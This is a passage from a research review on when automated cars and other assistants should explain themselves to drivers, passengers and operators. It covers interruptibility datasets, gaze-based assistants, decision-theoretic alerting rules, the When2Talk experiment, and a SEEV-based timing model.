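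These results make explanations harder to time, because the car often has to explain a maneuver. But the drivers in this study were steering and braking themselves, so maneuvers took up their attention. Someone whose car changes lanes by itself has more capacity to listen and may accept an explanation at that moment. The drivers' answers were also about information unrelated to driving, and a driver might decline a news headline but want to know the reason for an unexpected stop.

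The data may also leave out some of the worst moments, since drivers could stay silent if they felt answering was unsafe. Kim et al. (2019) note that such research relies on subjective measures, such as drivers' preferences and availability. A driver who feels free to listen may be overconfident.

Wu, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Learning When Agents Can Talk to Drivers Using the INAGT Dataset*, explored this possibility by having other people judge from the recordings whether each moment was safe. They then trained a neural network on data from the car, the cameras and the drivers' bodies. For the moments that outsiders judged safe, Wu, Ju and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.891. This score combines precision, the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct, with recall, the share of actual positive cases that it finds:

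$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The researchers trained the network to avoid classifying a bad moment as good, since that mistake could distract a driver. Even so, the network identified many moments when the car could speak. Most bad moments were short, so a message that can wait would not usually be delayed for long.

Sensors also fail in real cars. The public version of the dataset, *Is Now A Good Time?*, has complete records for only 45 of its 61 drivers.

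### Interrupting people who are not driving

Wang, Gupta and Martelaro (2025), in *Non-Emergency Notification Timing for Drivers Doing Non-Driving-Related Tasks in Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted this method to automated driving. Twenty-two people took the same simulated commute on four different days, driving briefly before letting the car take over. On the first day they did whatever they liked, and on the other three they played a game, watched lectures or read short stories on a tablet, with bonus payments for doing well.

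Every one to five minutes, a sound played every three seconds, getting louder until the participant said whether it was a good or bad moment for a non-emergency message. Unlike the drivers in the Prius, these participants could not stay silent for long. They gave 700 answers, of which 444 (63.4%) were "good".

Individual participants differed widely from the average. Three said "good" every time, while others' answers depended heavily on the task. From the participants' own accounts, Wang and colleagues identified four groups: those who were always available, those who put their task first, those whose availability depended on what was happening in the task, and those whose availability depended on their state of mind. The same activity can therefore call for different timing with different people, since one reader might accept a message at any point while another might want to finish the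 page first.

The researchers removed the three participants who always said "good" and trained a model on the remaining 603 answers, using gaze, head pose, tablet activity and data from the simulated car. The model performed significantly better than chance, and head pose and gaze were crucial to its predictions. When someone isn't driving, their attention depends less on the traffic than on what they are doing, so signals from the person become more useful. But the model predicts when a person will accept a message, and someone can welcome a message without having any question about the car's behavior.

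### Passengers who asked for explanations

Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *TimelyTale*, recorded when passengers wanted an explanation. They took 29 people on a 14.8-kilometre route along real roads in what appeared to be a self-driving car. A trained driver sat behind a partition with a half-mirror, which let the driver see out but hid them from the passenger. The researchers told passengers that the driver was there only because of regulations and would drive only before and after the test route. Afterwards, none of the passengers reported noticing that the driver had driven the test route.

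The rides lasted about 30 minutes on average. Passengers could use their phones, read, eat or look out of the window. Whenever they needed to know more about what the car was doing, they said "now" and then described the explanation they wanted. Two experimenters in the back recorded the requests and sometimes asked follow-up questions.

The car carried far more sensors than most studies use:

- A stereo camera and a laser scanner recorded the surroundings.
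- Motion sensors, satellite positioning and the car's diagnostic port recorded its movement, speed, throttle, braking and steering.
- Two depth cameras recorded the passenger's posture and activity, and a thermal camera recorded the temperature of the face.
- Pressure sensors covered the seat and backrest, with 1,024 on each.
- A wristband measured skin conductance, pulse, skin temperature and arm movement.

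Passengers asked for an explanation 4.5 times per ride on average, but two never asked and one asked 19 times. In about half of the requests, passengers wanted to know only what the car was doing, and in the rest they also wanted to know why. They asked most often about stopping (30%), slowing down (23%) and turning (17%). This was ordinary driving with no emergencies, which may be why passengers often didn't ask for a reason.

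### How well the model predicted requests

The researchers labeled the five seconds on either side of each request as a time when the passenger needed an explanation. They then trained several neural networks to recognize these periods from the car's motion and two of the wristband's measurements, skin conductance and the interval between heartbeats. The networks did not use the passengers' posture and activity, which the researchers had also recorded.

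The table gives the results for the network that did best with all the data.

| Data | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion sensors only | 75.63% | 85.18% | 51.70% |
| Plus speed, throttle, brake and steering | 84.33% | 77.85% | 69.64% |
| Plus skin conductance and heartbeat | 86.41% | 76.46% | 73.95% |

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because passengers rarely wanted an explanation. A model that never predicted a request would have been right 95.36% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging recall with specificity, the share of moments without a request that the model classifies correctly:

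$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{recall} + \text{specificity}}{2}$$

The model that never predicts a request has a recall of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. The best network has a balanced accuracy of 86.41% and a recall of 73.95%, which imply a specificity of about 98.9%.

Of 1,000 moments from these rides, about 46 would belong to periods around a request. The best network would identify 34 of them, miss 12, and mistakenly flag about 11 of the other 954. The number of messages would differ, since many neighboring moments belong to the same request, but these counts describe performance better than the 86% figure alone.

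It is less clear how well the model would work for a new passenger. The researchers divided the data into five parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other four. They kept all the data from each request in the same part, but not all the requests from each passenger. The model could therefore be trained on some of a passenger's requests and tested on others from the same ride.

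This matters because people differ in how often they ask for explanations. Four passengers asked more than ten times each, and together they made at least about 40% of all requests. People also differ in their normal skin conductance and heart rate. A network could use these differences to identify passengers who ask often, which would raise its score without improving its predictions for anyone else. Kim and colleagues report signs of overfitting, meaning that the networks had partly learned peculiarities of the training data.

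The wristband evidence is consistent with this concern but doesn't prove it. When the researchers shuffled one measurement at a time, the best network's performance fell most for skin conductance and heartbeat. Yet a network trained without either lost only about two points of balanced accuracy. Shuffling tests how much a trained network relies on a measurement, but a network retrained without that measurement can learn to use other data instead. The small loss is good news for designers, because passengers may not want to wear a wristband.

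Another problem is that half of each labeled period came after the passenger had said "now" and was describing the request to the experimenters. Speaking can change skin conductance and heart rate, so the network may have partly detected the act of asking. The researchers included these seconds to allow for delays in reporting, and balanced accuracy rose slightly, to 86.75%, when they extended the labels to ten seconds on either side and gave the network ten seconds of data. But a car needs to predict the request before the passenger makes it, and this score doesn't show how often the model could do that.

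### Asking depends on noticing

Passengers spent 42% of the time on their phones and 29% looking out of the window. Per hour spent on each activity, they asked for explanations most often while relaxing or looking out of the window, and less often while reading or using a phone. Kim and colleagues suggest that people need some awareness of the drive before they want to know more; for example, someone who hasn't noticed that the car has stopped at a green light won't ask why.

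The difference may have other causes. Curious or nervous passengers may have spent more time looking out of the window. Someone who felt the car slow down might also have looked up from the phone to find out why, in which case the question led to the looking. To limit this problem, the researchers counted passengers as looking out only if they did so before, during and after the request, within a ten-second period. This rules out a quick glance, but not a longer look that began with a question. The researchers call the result preliminary, with only about 130 requests spread over 11 activities.

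If asking does depend on noticing, requests are a poor guide to what an operator needs. A passenger who doesn't notice a harmless stop loses little without an explanation. A supervising driver absorbed in a phone also asks for nothing, but may be the person who most needs to know what the car is doing. A system trained only on requests could learn to withhold explanations in that situation.

Measuring the need for explanations by counting requests can also overestimate it. The researchers told passengers that the study was about explanations and gave them examples, which may have prompted some to ask for explanations they wouldn't otherwise have wanted. Offering people specific explanations can inflate the estimate further, because they tend to accept anything that seems to have no downside. Deters and colleagues call this the "why-not mentality", a term from earlier work.

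A system could look for signs in people's behavior that they need an explanation, rather than asking them. Deters and colleagues surveyed 66 people about times when they had needed an explanation from everyday software, and compiled 17 behavioral signs, 8 system events and 14 emotions or physical reactions. One behavioral sign is entering the wrong password several times, since a single wrong entry may be just a typing mistake. In a car waiting at a green light, a comparable sign might be the supervising driver's foot moving to the accelerator. But the list comes from people's memories of using software, and the survey did not test whether the signs can predict a need for explanation as it arises.

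### Gaze and anxiety

A car could use passengers' gaze to tell when they needed reassurance if anxious passengers looked around differently from calm ones. *A Transparency Paradox*, an Oxford study, tested this with 39 people who wore a virtual reality headset with an eye tracker and rode in a simulated self-driving car they could not control. They heard either vague explanations or specific ones, which sometimes revealed that the car had misidentified another road user.

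The researchers expected anxiety to correlate with fixations and saccades, the quick jumps between fixations, because anxious people are often more alert and more easily distracted. Passengers became more anxious when specific explanations revealed the car's errors, but the researchers found no significant link between anxiety and gaze patterns.

This doesn't rule out a link between anxiety and gaze. The researchers had planned the sample size around a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a weaker one. The passengers' anxiety also came partly from what they heard, which might have had little effect on where they looked. A passenger worried by something on the road might behave differently. Still, the result doesn't support using gaze to detect anxiety. A car that responded to supposed anxiety with more detail could also make passengers more anxious, since the detailed explanations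 made these passengers anxious.

### When a steady gaze means concentration

Two assistants from 2026 use gaze to help people with pictures or text. Both show that it is difficult to work out what people need from where they look, though neither was designed for operators.

*Gaze-Informed Proactive AI Assistance for Children Exploring Picture Books* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes Ollie, an assistant that tells children stories about a picture. Every half second, Ollie measures how concentrated the child's gaze is on one part of the picture. A statistical model then estimates whether the child is attending to that part or just looking around. When the child's attention seems stable, Ollie starts a story about what the child is looking at.

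Two eye-tracking experts from the research team marked periods of attention in recordings of four children, and the researchers compared Ollie's timing with the experts' labels. The model had a precision of 79% and a recall of 77%. A simpler rule, which waited until the child had looked at the same part for three seconds, had a precision of 99% but a recall of only 26%. With a longer wait, a system can be more certain about where someone is looking, but it misses most of the moments when it could respond.

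In the main study, 22 children looked at the part of the picture Ollie was describing for an average of 6.5 seconds when its stories were based on their gaze, and 1.7 seconds when it ignored their gaze. Fifteen preferred the gaze-based version. However, the version that ignored gaze started after a fixed three seconds and picked parts of the picture at random, so the two versions differed in both timing and subject. The improvement may have come mostly from talking about what the child was already looking at.

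The researchers warn that their main assumption may not hold for other tasks. Ollie treats stable attention as a good time to speak, but longer fixations can also accompany higher mental workload. A person with a steady gaze may be working something out and have no capacity for a message. For example, a supervising driver who takes a long look at a side street could be judging whether a van is about to pull out.

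In *From Gaze to Guidance*, Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tried to infer when readers were confused. Thirty-six people read short passages while wearing glasses that recorded what they saw and where they looked. A language model examined the recordings for signs of difficulty, and a voice assistant then helped with the parts where it found them. Readers remembered more facts with this assistant than with one that had only the text (96.3% against 88.9%, p = .019), but did not do significantly better on tests of definitions or deeper understanding.

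The system sometimes treated rereading as a sign of confusion when readers were confirming something they understood well, and skimming as a sign that they needed help when they already knew the topic. Similarly, a driver who looks at the explanation display several times may be puzzled by the message or just checking that it is still there.

Danry and colleagues originally planned for the assistant to interrupt during reading. In pilot sessions, the interruptions often came at bad moments and frustrated readers, even when the system had correctly identified what they were struggling with. A person can therefore need an explanation and still not be ready for it. The researchers moved the help to the end of each passage, but a car that is about to brake can rarely delay its explanation. Speed would also be a problem in a car, since the system took 4.1 seconds on average to make help available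 after a reader's look, more than half of the seven-second lead time in the Michigan experiment.

### Why robot operators move their eyes

A remote supervisor may have to watch several machines at once, so a shift of gaze from one to another could show which machine needs explaining. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, studied why people make these shifts. Twelve people with no relevant experience watched eight minutes of video of two robots doing separate tasks, with three camera views of each robot. The videos were recordings, so the participants could not intervene. They spoke to the robots to stay engaged, which may have affected where they looked.

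Afterwards, the participants replayed a sample of their gaze shifts and explained why they had moved from one view to another. One had "just wanted to check" how the other robot was doing, while another had seen a bottle-like object and wanted to verify what it was. An eye tracker would record both as a jump between views, but they call for different messages, because a progress report might satisfy the first person but would be useless to the second.

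Robots attracted more attention when handling objects or carrying out a task than when driving around or idle. People watching the same type of scene agreed fairly well on which actions drew their attention. Agreement within these groups was 0.54 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), but only 0.24 across all 12 participants. A system that learned an operator's habits in a kitchen might therefore misjudge the same operator in a hallway. Zhou and colleagues could not separate the effect of the scene from that of the person, because each type of scene had four viewers, who each watched different excerpts.

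The participants' reasons are not entirely reliable either. Several doubted whether they were remembering what they had thought at the time or making up a plausible story from the replay. Interrupting them during the task would have avoided this problem but could have changed where they looked. Participants also raised privacy concerns, and the researchers warn that employers could use detailed records of operators' gaze for surveillance.

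The interviews suggest that people who fail to understand a machine do not always search for a cause. When participants could tell what a robot was trying to do, they kept watching it purposefully, but their gaze became more passive when its intentions were unclear. One felt bored when a robot got stuck and paid attention again only when it seemed to have found something. Bairy and Fränzle's passengers at the green light look around for the reason they have stopped, and a system could try to detect that search, but an operator who has given up trying to understand might just look idle.

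## Rules for speaking now, waiting or staying silent

Even a system that could measure someone's attention perfectly would still have to decide when to speak. A car that detects that its passenger is absorbed in a film must decide whether to interrupt with news of a blocked road, wait until the film ends, or stay silent because the passenger may not need the news.

### Weighing interruption against delay

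The usual framing of this decision comes from office software. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (2013, first presented at a conference in 1999), Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel asked when a computer should tell its user about a new email. Their rule compares how much an alert would disrupt the user with what the user would lose by finding out later.

The cost of an alert depends on what the user is doing, which the computer can only guess. Their model used evidence such as the user's calendar, sounds in the office, and mouse and keyboard activity to give each possible state of attention a probability. The expected cost of an alert (ECA) is the average over these states:

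$$ECA = \sum_j C(A, F_j)\,p(F_j)$$

Here $C(A, F_j)$ is the cost of alert $A$ when the user is in state $F_j$, and $p(F_j)$ is the probability of that state. Suppose a passenger is 70% likely to be absorbed in a film, when the cost of an alert is 6, and 30% likely to be looking idly out of the window, when the cost is 1. The expected cost is $0.7 \times 6 + 0.3 \times 1 = 4.5$.

The loss from delay depends on the message. In the simplest version of the model, an unread message loses value at a constant rate, $r$. Without an alert, the user will find the email at the next check of the inbox, which the computer expects in $T$ seconds. An alert now saves the loss over that time, so the computer should give it when

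$$rT > ECA$$

In a car, the closest equivalent to checking an inbox is a passenger looking up and working out why the car has stopped. With a pedestrian in front of the windscreen, this takes a moment, so $T$ is small and a message adds little. At the green light it could take much longer, and the passengers would also have to search for the reason, which takes effort that the email rule doesn't count.

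The same reasoning shows when to wait. If an interruption costs $C_{\text{now}}$ at the moment and $C_{\text{later}}$ after a delay of $d$ seconds, waiting is better when the saving exceeds the value lost:

$$C_{\text{now}} - C_{\text{later}} > rd$$

In an invented example, interrupting a passenger does 5 units of harm now but only 1 at a task boundary 10 seconds away, so waiting avoids 4 units of harm. If the message loses 0.2 units of value a second, it loses 2 by the boundary, so the car should wait. If it loses 0.5 a second, it loses 5, so the car should speak now. The two options are equal at 0.4 a second.

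To include silence as an option, the car also needs a starting value for the message. The table takes that value and subtracts the harm of interrupting and any loss from delay.

| Message | Speak now | Wait 10 seconds | Stay silent | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 8, loses 0.2 a second | 8 − 5 = 3 | 8 − 2 − 1 = 5 | 0 | Wait |
| Worth 8, loses 0.5 a second | 8 − 5 = 3 | 8 − 5 − 1 = 2 | 0 | Speak now |
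| Worth 2, loses 0.2 a second | 2 − 5 = −3 | 2 − 2 − 1 = −1 | 0 | Stay silent |

The case assumes that the car correctly predicts when the boundary will come. Suppose instead that there is only a 50% chance of a boundary in 10 seconds, and that interrupting without one still causes a loss of 5. For the message that loses 0.2 a second, the expected loss from waiting is now $2 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 5 = 5$, the same as from speaking at once. An unreliable forecast of the passenger's activity can therefore remove the whole benefit of waiting.

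A constant rate of loss is also a simplification. Horvitz and colleagues note that an email about a meeting typically loses value more slowly once the meeting is over, because the reader then has few options left. The value of explaining a maneuver probably changes in a similar way. If the car will brake in six seconds, a message can prepare the passenger only during those six seconds, so a boundary after ten seconds is too late, even if a message then would barely interrupt. The value can also rise before it falls, as at the green light, where the message means little until the passengers can see the junction. Optimization over time, as in Bairy and Fränzle's algorithm, can account for both patterns.

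A system can deliver several messages in one interruption. Horvitz and colleagues add up the value of the waiting messages and subtract a single penalty, which grows with the amount of information. If a car slowed for road works and then changed its route while the passenger was on the phone, it could mention both in one sentence after the call. Adding the values overstates the benefit if the messages concern the same thing, for example if the road works were the reason for the new route.

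The hardest part of applying these rules is estimating how much harm an interruption or a delay would do. An interruption might make a supervising driver miss a cyclist, and a delay might lead the driver to override the car at the wrong moment. Nobody has measured either harm for explanations on a common scale.

### Evidence for waiting until a task boundary

The invented case also assumes that interrupting someone at a task boundary disrupts them much less. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, tested this with 50 people doing short computer tasks, such as adding four numbers or counting a word in a table. From time to time, a window covered their work with a different task, such as choosing a headline for a news summary or deciding whether to sell some shares. The window appeared about halfway through a task for half the participants and between tasks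 for the rest.

People took 3% to 27% longer to finish a task when a window appeared in the middle of it than when the same people worked without interruption. Windows between tasks caused no significant slowing. People interrupted mid-task also made twice as many errors as those interrupted between tasks (0.22 per task against 0.11) and rated the interruptions 31% to 106% more annoying, depending on the task. Their anxiety rose by 11.7 points on a scale from 20 to 80, compared with 6.3 points for the other group.

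Within the mid-task group, people made about as many errors on tasks without a window as on tasks with one, so the extra errors did not come mainly from the interrupted tasks. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people were holding back some attention in case another window appeared. If passengers do the same, a car that often speaks at bad moments could disturb their concentration even while it is quiet.

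Finishing a task does not completely free a person's attention. People found windows that appeared between tasks more annoying when the tasks were hard, and one said that the harder the task, the more they "wanted a break" before the next thing. A car might therefore do better to wait briefly after a passenger's phone call ends before speaking.

The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to explanations. Each window took about 20 seconds of work and required a decision, whereas a passenger can hear an explanation in a few seconds and doesn't have to reply, so the benefit of waiting may be smaller in a car. The wait may also be longer than the "few seconds" that Bailey and Konstan mention. Their tasks took 15 to 46 seconds without interruption, so someone halfway through one was about 8 to 23 seconds from the next boundary.

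Some moments within a single task are also better for interrupting than others. Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?*, used a model of each task's structure to predict the best moments, and interruptions at those moments caused less annoyance, frustration and time pressure.

In such experiments, the researchers knew the tasks in advance and triggered the interruptions themselves. Iqbal and Bailey, in *Oasis* (2010), automated the process for ordinary computer work. Their system watches what the user does, detects breakpoints as they happen, and holds each notification until a suitable one. It distinguishes three sizes of breakpoint:

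- A fine breakpoint separates the smallest meaningful steps, such as editing code and then compiling it.
- A medium breakpoint separates larger steps, such as work on two files in the same project.
- A coarse breakpoint separates whole activities, such as programming and choosing music.

Coarser breakpoints make interruptions less disruptive but come less often, so the program that sends the notification specifies which size to wait for. By the same logic, a car could give an urgent explanation at the next fine breakpoint and hold news of a slight delay until a coarse one.

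Desktop software can record every click, which gives Oasis an advantage that a car may lack. A car could get similar data from a passenger's phone, with permission, but not if the passenger is reading a paperback. Drivers who are supervising the car pose a different problem, because watching the road is one continuous task with few clear breaks. Bailey and Konstan cite a 1999 experiment by McFarlane in which interrupting a task that needed continuous attention hurt performance on both that task and the interrupting one.

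### A limit on waiting

A system that waits for a good moment may wait too long. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, 2005) studies a remedy called bounded deferral. The system holds a message until the user is free, but delivers it after a set maximum delay even if the user is still busy.

One study examined records from 113 people at Microsoft, who had set their own rules for when they counted as busy. Over three working days, the 4,803 busy spells lasted 43 seconds on average, and most ended within a minute or two. In a separate analysis of two people's email, holding alerts for up to four minutes would have cut the number that arrived during busy spells from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to none for the other. These figures come from logs, so they don't show how people would have felt about the delays.

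The average wait for a message that arrives during a busy spell can be longer than the average busy spell, because a message arriving at a random time is more likely to land in a long spell than a short one. Horvitz and colleagues treat the length of the busy spells as an upper limit on the wait, since a message usually arrives partway through a spell. That limit holds for any single spell but not for the averages. Given the standard deviation they report, 52 seconds, the average wait would be about 53 seconds, which is longer than the average spell of 43 seconds.

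Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, use decision theory to calculate the best maximum delay. For an explanation of a maneuver, that delay depends mostly on when the maneuver will happen. If the car will change lanes in 12 seconds, and the explanation takes three seconds to speak and two to understand, the car has to start speaking within seven seconds. A passenger as busy as these office workers would often still be busy by then. Bounded deferral should therefore help more with news about the route or arrival time than with explanations of upcoming maneuvers.

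### Which scenes need an explanation

A car also needs a rule for which events warrant a message. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *To Explain or Not to Explain*, asked 18 people, mostly students, to watch 38 short driving videos without explanations and imagine they were passengers in a self-driving car. After each video, participants rated the need for an explanation from 1 to 10.

The average rating ranged from 2.27 for one video to 8.22 for another, so the scene clearly made a difference. But participants also disagreed a great deal about the same scene, with an average standard deviation of 2.97. Simple labels for the scenes predicted the ratings poorly:

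| Type of scene | Correlation with rated need |
|---|---|
| Near crash | 0.18 |
| Merging or changing lanes | 0.12 |
| Slowing down | 0.11 |
| Parking | 0.10 |
| Pedestrians | 0.02 |
| Stop sign | 0.01 |

Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 3% of the differences between ratings. Shen and colleagues nevertheless conclude from it that explanations are "highly necessary" in near-crash situations. A system that explained itself in every near crash and stayed silent at every stop sign would match the direction of these results, but it would often be wrong about a particular passenger.

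The differences between people were similar in size. Participants classed as aggressive drivers gave ratings 18% lower than cautious drivers did. People who paid more attention to a video tended to see more need for an explanation (correlation of 0.19), which fits the idea that people have to notice an event before they have a question about it.

Shen and colleagues also report that people agree more about near crashes than about ordinary driving. They base this on just two videos, the one with the least disagreement, in which the car braked suddenly (standard deviation 2.11), and the one with the most, in which it gradually sped up (3.41). If nearly everyone rated the sudden braking close to 10, the scale itself would have limited how much their ratings could differ.

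If the finding holds, the scenes that people most agree need an explanation are also the ones that give the car the least time to explain beforehand.

To train a model, the researchers had five students mark when an explanation was needed in each of 1,103 videos and rate the need from 0 to 1. The students chose moments between the first sight of the hazard and the car's response, because earlier research favored explaining before the action. Since the data were labeled according to that advice, they can't be used to test it.

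The model uses four seconds of video to determine whether the car should explain itself at the end of the clip. The researchers measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a moment that needs an explanation than to one that doesn't. Its AUC was between 0.63 and 0.68, depending on how great the need for an explanation had to be to count. Random guessing should give 0.50 on average, but the researchers' random baseline reached 0.54 to 0.58, so the model's advantage is modest. The video also shows only the road, so the model could learn that a sudden stop usually needs explaining, but not that a particular passenger is asleep.

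### Explanations that appear when risk is high

Kim and colleagues tested risk as a trigger on real roads in their 2023 study, *What and When to Explain?*. People rode as passengers in an actual vehicle while a mixed-reality system added visual explanations to what they saw. Atakishiyev and colleagues note that an experimenter secretly played the part of the automation. The study varied two things:

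- Content: the display showed what the car had perceived around it, which parts of the scene its software was attending to, or both.
- Timing: the display was on all the time, or only in risky situations.

The clearest results concern content. Showing passengers what the car had perceived improved their ratings of usability, trust and safety, as well as their situation awareness, without adding to their mental workload. The display gave no reason for the car's behavior, but a passenger who sees an outline around a cyclist can probably work out why the car is slowing down.

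The result for timing is more limited. Kim and colleagues conclude that a car could use the estimated probability of risk in traffic to decide when to show explanations, particularly when passengers have too much information to take in. Atakishiyev and colleagues summarize the study as showing that people preferred explanations in critical and risky situations to a continuous stream of them. The gains in trust and situation awareness came from showing what the car had perceived, not from timing explanations by risk.

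Higher trust in this study also isn't evidence that trust was better calibrated. Passengers were judging a car with a human driver, so a real automated system might have deserved more trust or less.

Risk is a convenient trigger for explanations because the car already estimates it to drive. But a display that appears only at dangerous moments draws the eye at exactly those moments. This is harmless for a passenger, but a supervising driver may need to be watching the road, even if the display is on the windscreen. A continuous but quiet display might be safer for operators than one that suddenly lights up, although the study could not test this because its passengers had no duty to supervise the car.

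### When2Talk

*When2Talk*, a September 2026 experiment by Hamid and colleagues, comes closest to testing the full choice between speaking, waiting and staying silent. It compared two policies for a talking car. One spoke as soon as anything happened. The other, a "context-sensitive" policy, spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or said nothing, depending on the event and what the passenger was doing.

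All 41 passengers, aged 19 to 30, experienced both policies, in an order that varied by passenger. At different points in the ride, they watched the road, did a counting task on a phone with regular advertisement breaks, or watched a video without breaks. Each activity included one important and one minor event, making six contexts. When both policies called for speech, passengers heard the same recording under each.

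Participants rated each event on seven-point scales. The averages over all six contexts were:

| Rating | Always speaking at once | Context-sensitive | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 3.71 | 2.14 | < .001 |
| Appropriateness | 4.50 | 5.09 | .019 |
| Trust in the decision to speak or not | 4.95 | 4.96 | .959 |
| Usefulness | 4.51 | 3.71 | < .001 |

The context-sensitive policy interrupted passengers much less, but they also found it less useful. Subtracting one change from the other would be misleading, because a point of interruption may not matter as much as a point of usefulness. The appropriateness rating is a better guide because passengers weigh the two themselves, and they rated the context-sensitive policy about half a point higher.

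The averages don't show the large difference between waiting and staying silent. In each pair of ratings below, the first is from when the car always spoke at once, and the second is from the context-sensitive policy.

| Event and activity | Context-sensitive choice | Interruption | Usefulness | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicle, phone task | Speak at once | 1.90 → 2.46 | 5.88 → 5.93 | 6.05 → 6.07 |
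| Later arrival time, phone task | Wait | 4.02 → 2.56 | 3.98 → 4.22 | 4.17 → 5.20 |
| Blocked drop-off point, video | Wait | 4.34 → 2.51 | 5.10 → 4.78 | 4.05 → 5.00 |
| Pedestrian crossing, watching road | Stay silent | 3.68 → 1.49 | 4.71 → 2.39 | 4.66 → 4.46 |
| Road works, watching road | Stay silent | 3.90 → 1.63 | 3.85 → 2.51 | 4.37 → 4.61 |
| Mild slowdown, video | Stay silent | 4.39 → 2.20 | 3.56 → 2.44 | 3.68 → 5.20 |

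When the car waited, passengers felt less interrupted and found the message about as useful as before. Usefulness fell overall almost entirely because of the three contexts where the car stayed silent, in which the average dropped from 4.04 to 2.45.

The waiting rule predicts this. A later arrival time and a blocked drop-off point affect the end of the ride, so news of them loses little value in 20 seconds. A message about an approaching emergency vehicle loses its value quickly, and the context-sensitive policy also delivered it at once.

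The results for waiting are less clear evidence that messages should be timed to task boundaries. During the phone task, the delayed message arrived in an advertisement break. The video had no such breaks, yet the delay reduced interruption at least as much there (by 1.83 points, compared with 1.46 for the phone task). Something other than a break must have helped the passengers watching the video, and the experiment cannot show what.

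In the silent contexts, a low interruption rating was almost certain because a car that says nothing can hardly interrupt anyone. A low usefulness rating was also likely, since there was no message to rate. Appropriateness is again more informative. Passengers rated silence as significantly more appropriate than speech only for the mild slowdown. They could see the pedestrian and the road works for themselves, but in those cases they did not rate silence as significantly more or less appropriate than a message.

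Ratings can vary even when the timing doesn't change. For the emergency vehicle, both policies played the same message at the same moment, yet passengers rated it about half a point more interrupting under the context-sensitive policy (p = .036), perhaps because a voice stands out more in a quieter car. Waiting or staying silent changed the ratings much more.

For each event, the experiment compared speaking at once with either waiting or staying silent, but not both. For example, no participant heard a delayed message about the pedestrian, and none rode past the blocked drop-off point without a message. Waiting worked for two events and silence had mixed results for three others, but the experiment does not show that waiting would have been better than silence for any of them.

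### What passengers lose when the car is silent

A message about a visible event can be useful because a passenger who sees a pedestrian doesn't necessarily know that the car has detected the pedestrian too. One participant said that hearing about an event "confirms that the car noticed". This participant trusted the car's choice least when it was silent, because they could not tell whether it had detected the event for the right reason. Another participant didn't need narration for things that were "already obvious from the windshield".

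The car's movements provide some of this evidence, since a car that slows for a pedestrian has probably detected them. But passengers can't see this until the car starts to brake.

Hamid and colleagues propose acknowledging an event separately from explaining it. The car could say "Pedestrian ahead" at once and leave out the details or give them later. Several participants favored this, and one wrote that "a short acknowledgment is enough for me". It would take less attention than a full message while still showing passengers what the car had detected. The experiment did not include such a message, so it is unknown how much it would interrupt passengers.

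Passengers who trusted automated vehicles more before the ride rated the context-sensitive policy more favorably relative to constant speech. The correlations were .79 for appropriateness, .72 for trust and .64 for usefulness (all p < .001), which are very strong for ratings of this kind. Prior trust did not correlate significantly with how much less interrupted passengers felt (r = −.14). Passengers with low trust also found the quieter car less intrusive, but they still wanted it to speak.

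Average trust did not change, but the context-sensitive policy tended to raise trust among people who already trusted automated vehicles and to lower it among those who did not.

A car that talks more to distrustful passengers and less to trusting ones could harm trust calibration, even though it might please both groups. Trusting passengers would get little evidence about what the car detects, although some of them may trust it too much and have the most to learn from a mistake. Such misplaced trust would be more dangerous in a driver who is supervising the car.

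### Deciding from a live estimate of attention

In *When2Talk*, the researchers chose the context-sensitive policy's six actions before recruiting participants, based on what the passenger could see and whether the message would still be useful later. The policy did not estimate attention. A phone app told participants what to do, so the system always knew their activity, and the delay was always 20 seconds. The experiment shows that passengers can benefit from a sensible policy when the car knows exactly what they are doing. A real car would have to infer this and would sometimes be wrong.

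Oasis and the picture-book assistant Ollie act on live estimates, but not in cars. As of late 2026, no published driving study appears to have estimated a person's attention during the ride, used the estimate to choose when to explain, and compared the result with a fixed policy.

Some of the parts needed to time explanations already exist. The model that Kim and colleagues trained on the TimelyTale rides predicts when passengers will ask for an explanation, but only from recordings. *Human-centric Intelligibility for Automated Vehicles* (Kim and Kim, 2025) reports that a model using the car's motion and the passenger's physiological state can identify good moments to explain, but it still describes a car that adapts its explanations to each passenger as a goal.

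*Explainability in Automated Driving* proposes a framework in which the car compares its own information with what the driver has perceived and understood, and generates an explanation from the difference. It would mention the ambulance only to a driver who had missed it. This would be a better trigger than risk alone, but neither SEEV nor an eye tracker can reliably show whether the driver has noticed a particular vehicle and understood why it matters.

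## Calculating the best moment with SEEV

Bairy and Fränzle's algorithm compares every second until an event, such as the stop at a green light, and picks the second with the lowest expected mental workload, whereas the waiting rule from email software only compares speaking now with speaking at one later moment. The algorithm needs no eye tracker because it predicts the passenger's attention with a simplified version of SEEV. The passenger is simulated and has no task other than riding.

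### A game against chance

The method treats the ride as a game with one-second turns. Each turn, the car's explanation system chooses whether to speak, and chance determines whether the passenger starts looking around for the cause of the car's behavior. Bairy and Fränzle call this a 1.5-player game because chance, which has no goal and follows fixed probabilities, counts as half a player. It is more commonly called a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice in which each choice carries a penalty and changes the probabilities of what follows.

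At any moment the game is in one of three states. The car hasn't explained yet, or it has explained, or the passenger no longer needs an explanation. The last can happen because the passenger has already checked the surroundings or because the situation has resolved itself. Each second adds some workload:

| What happens in the second | Workload |
|---|---|
| No explanation yet, and the passenger searches for the cause | 0.4 |
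| No explanation yet, and the passenger doesn't search | 0.2 |
| The car explains | 0.3 |
| The car has already explained | 0.1 |
| The passenger no longer needs an explanation | 0 |

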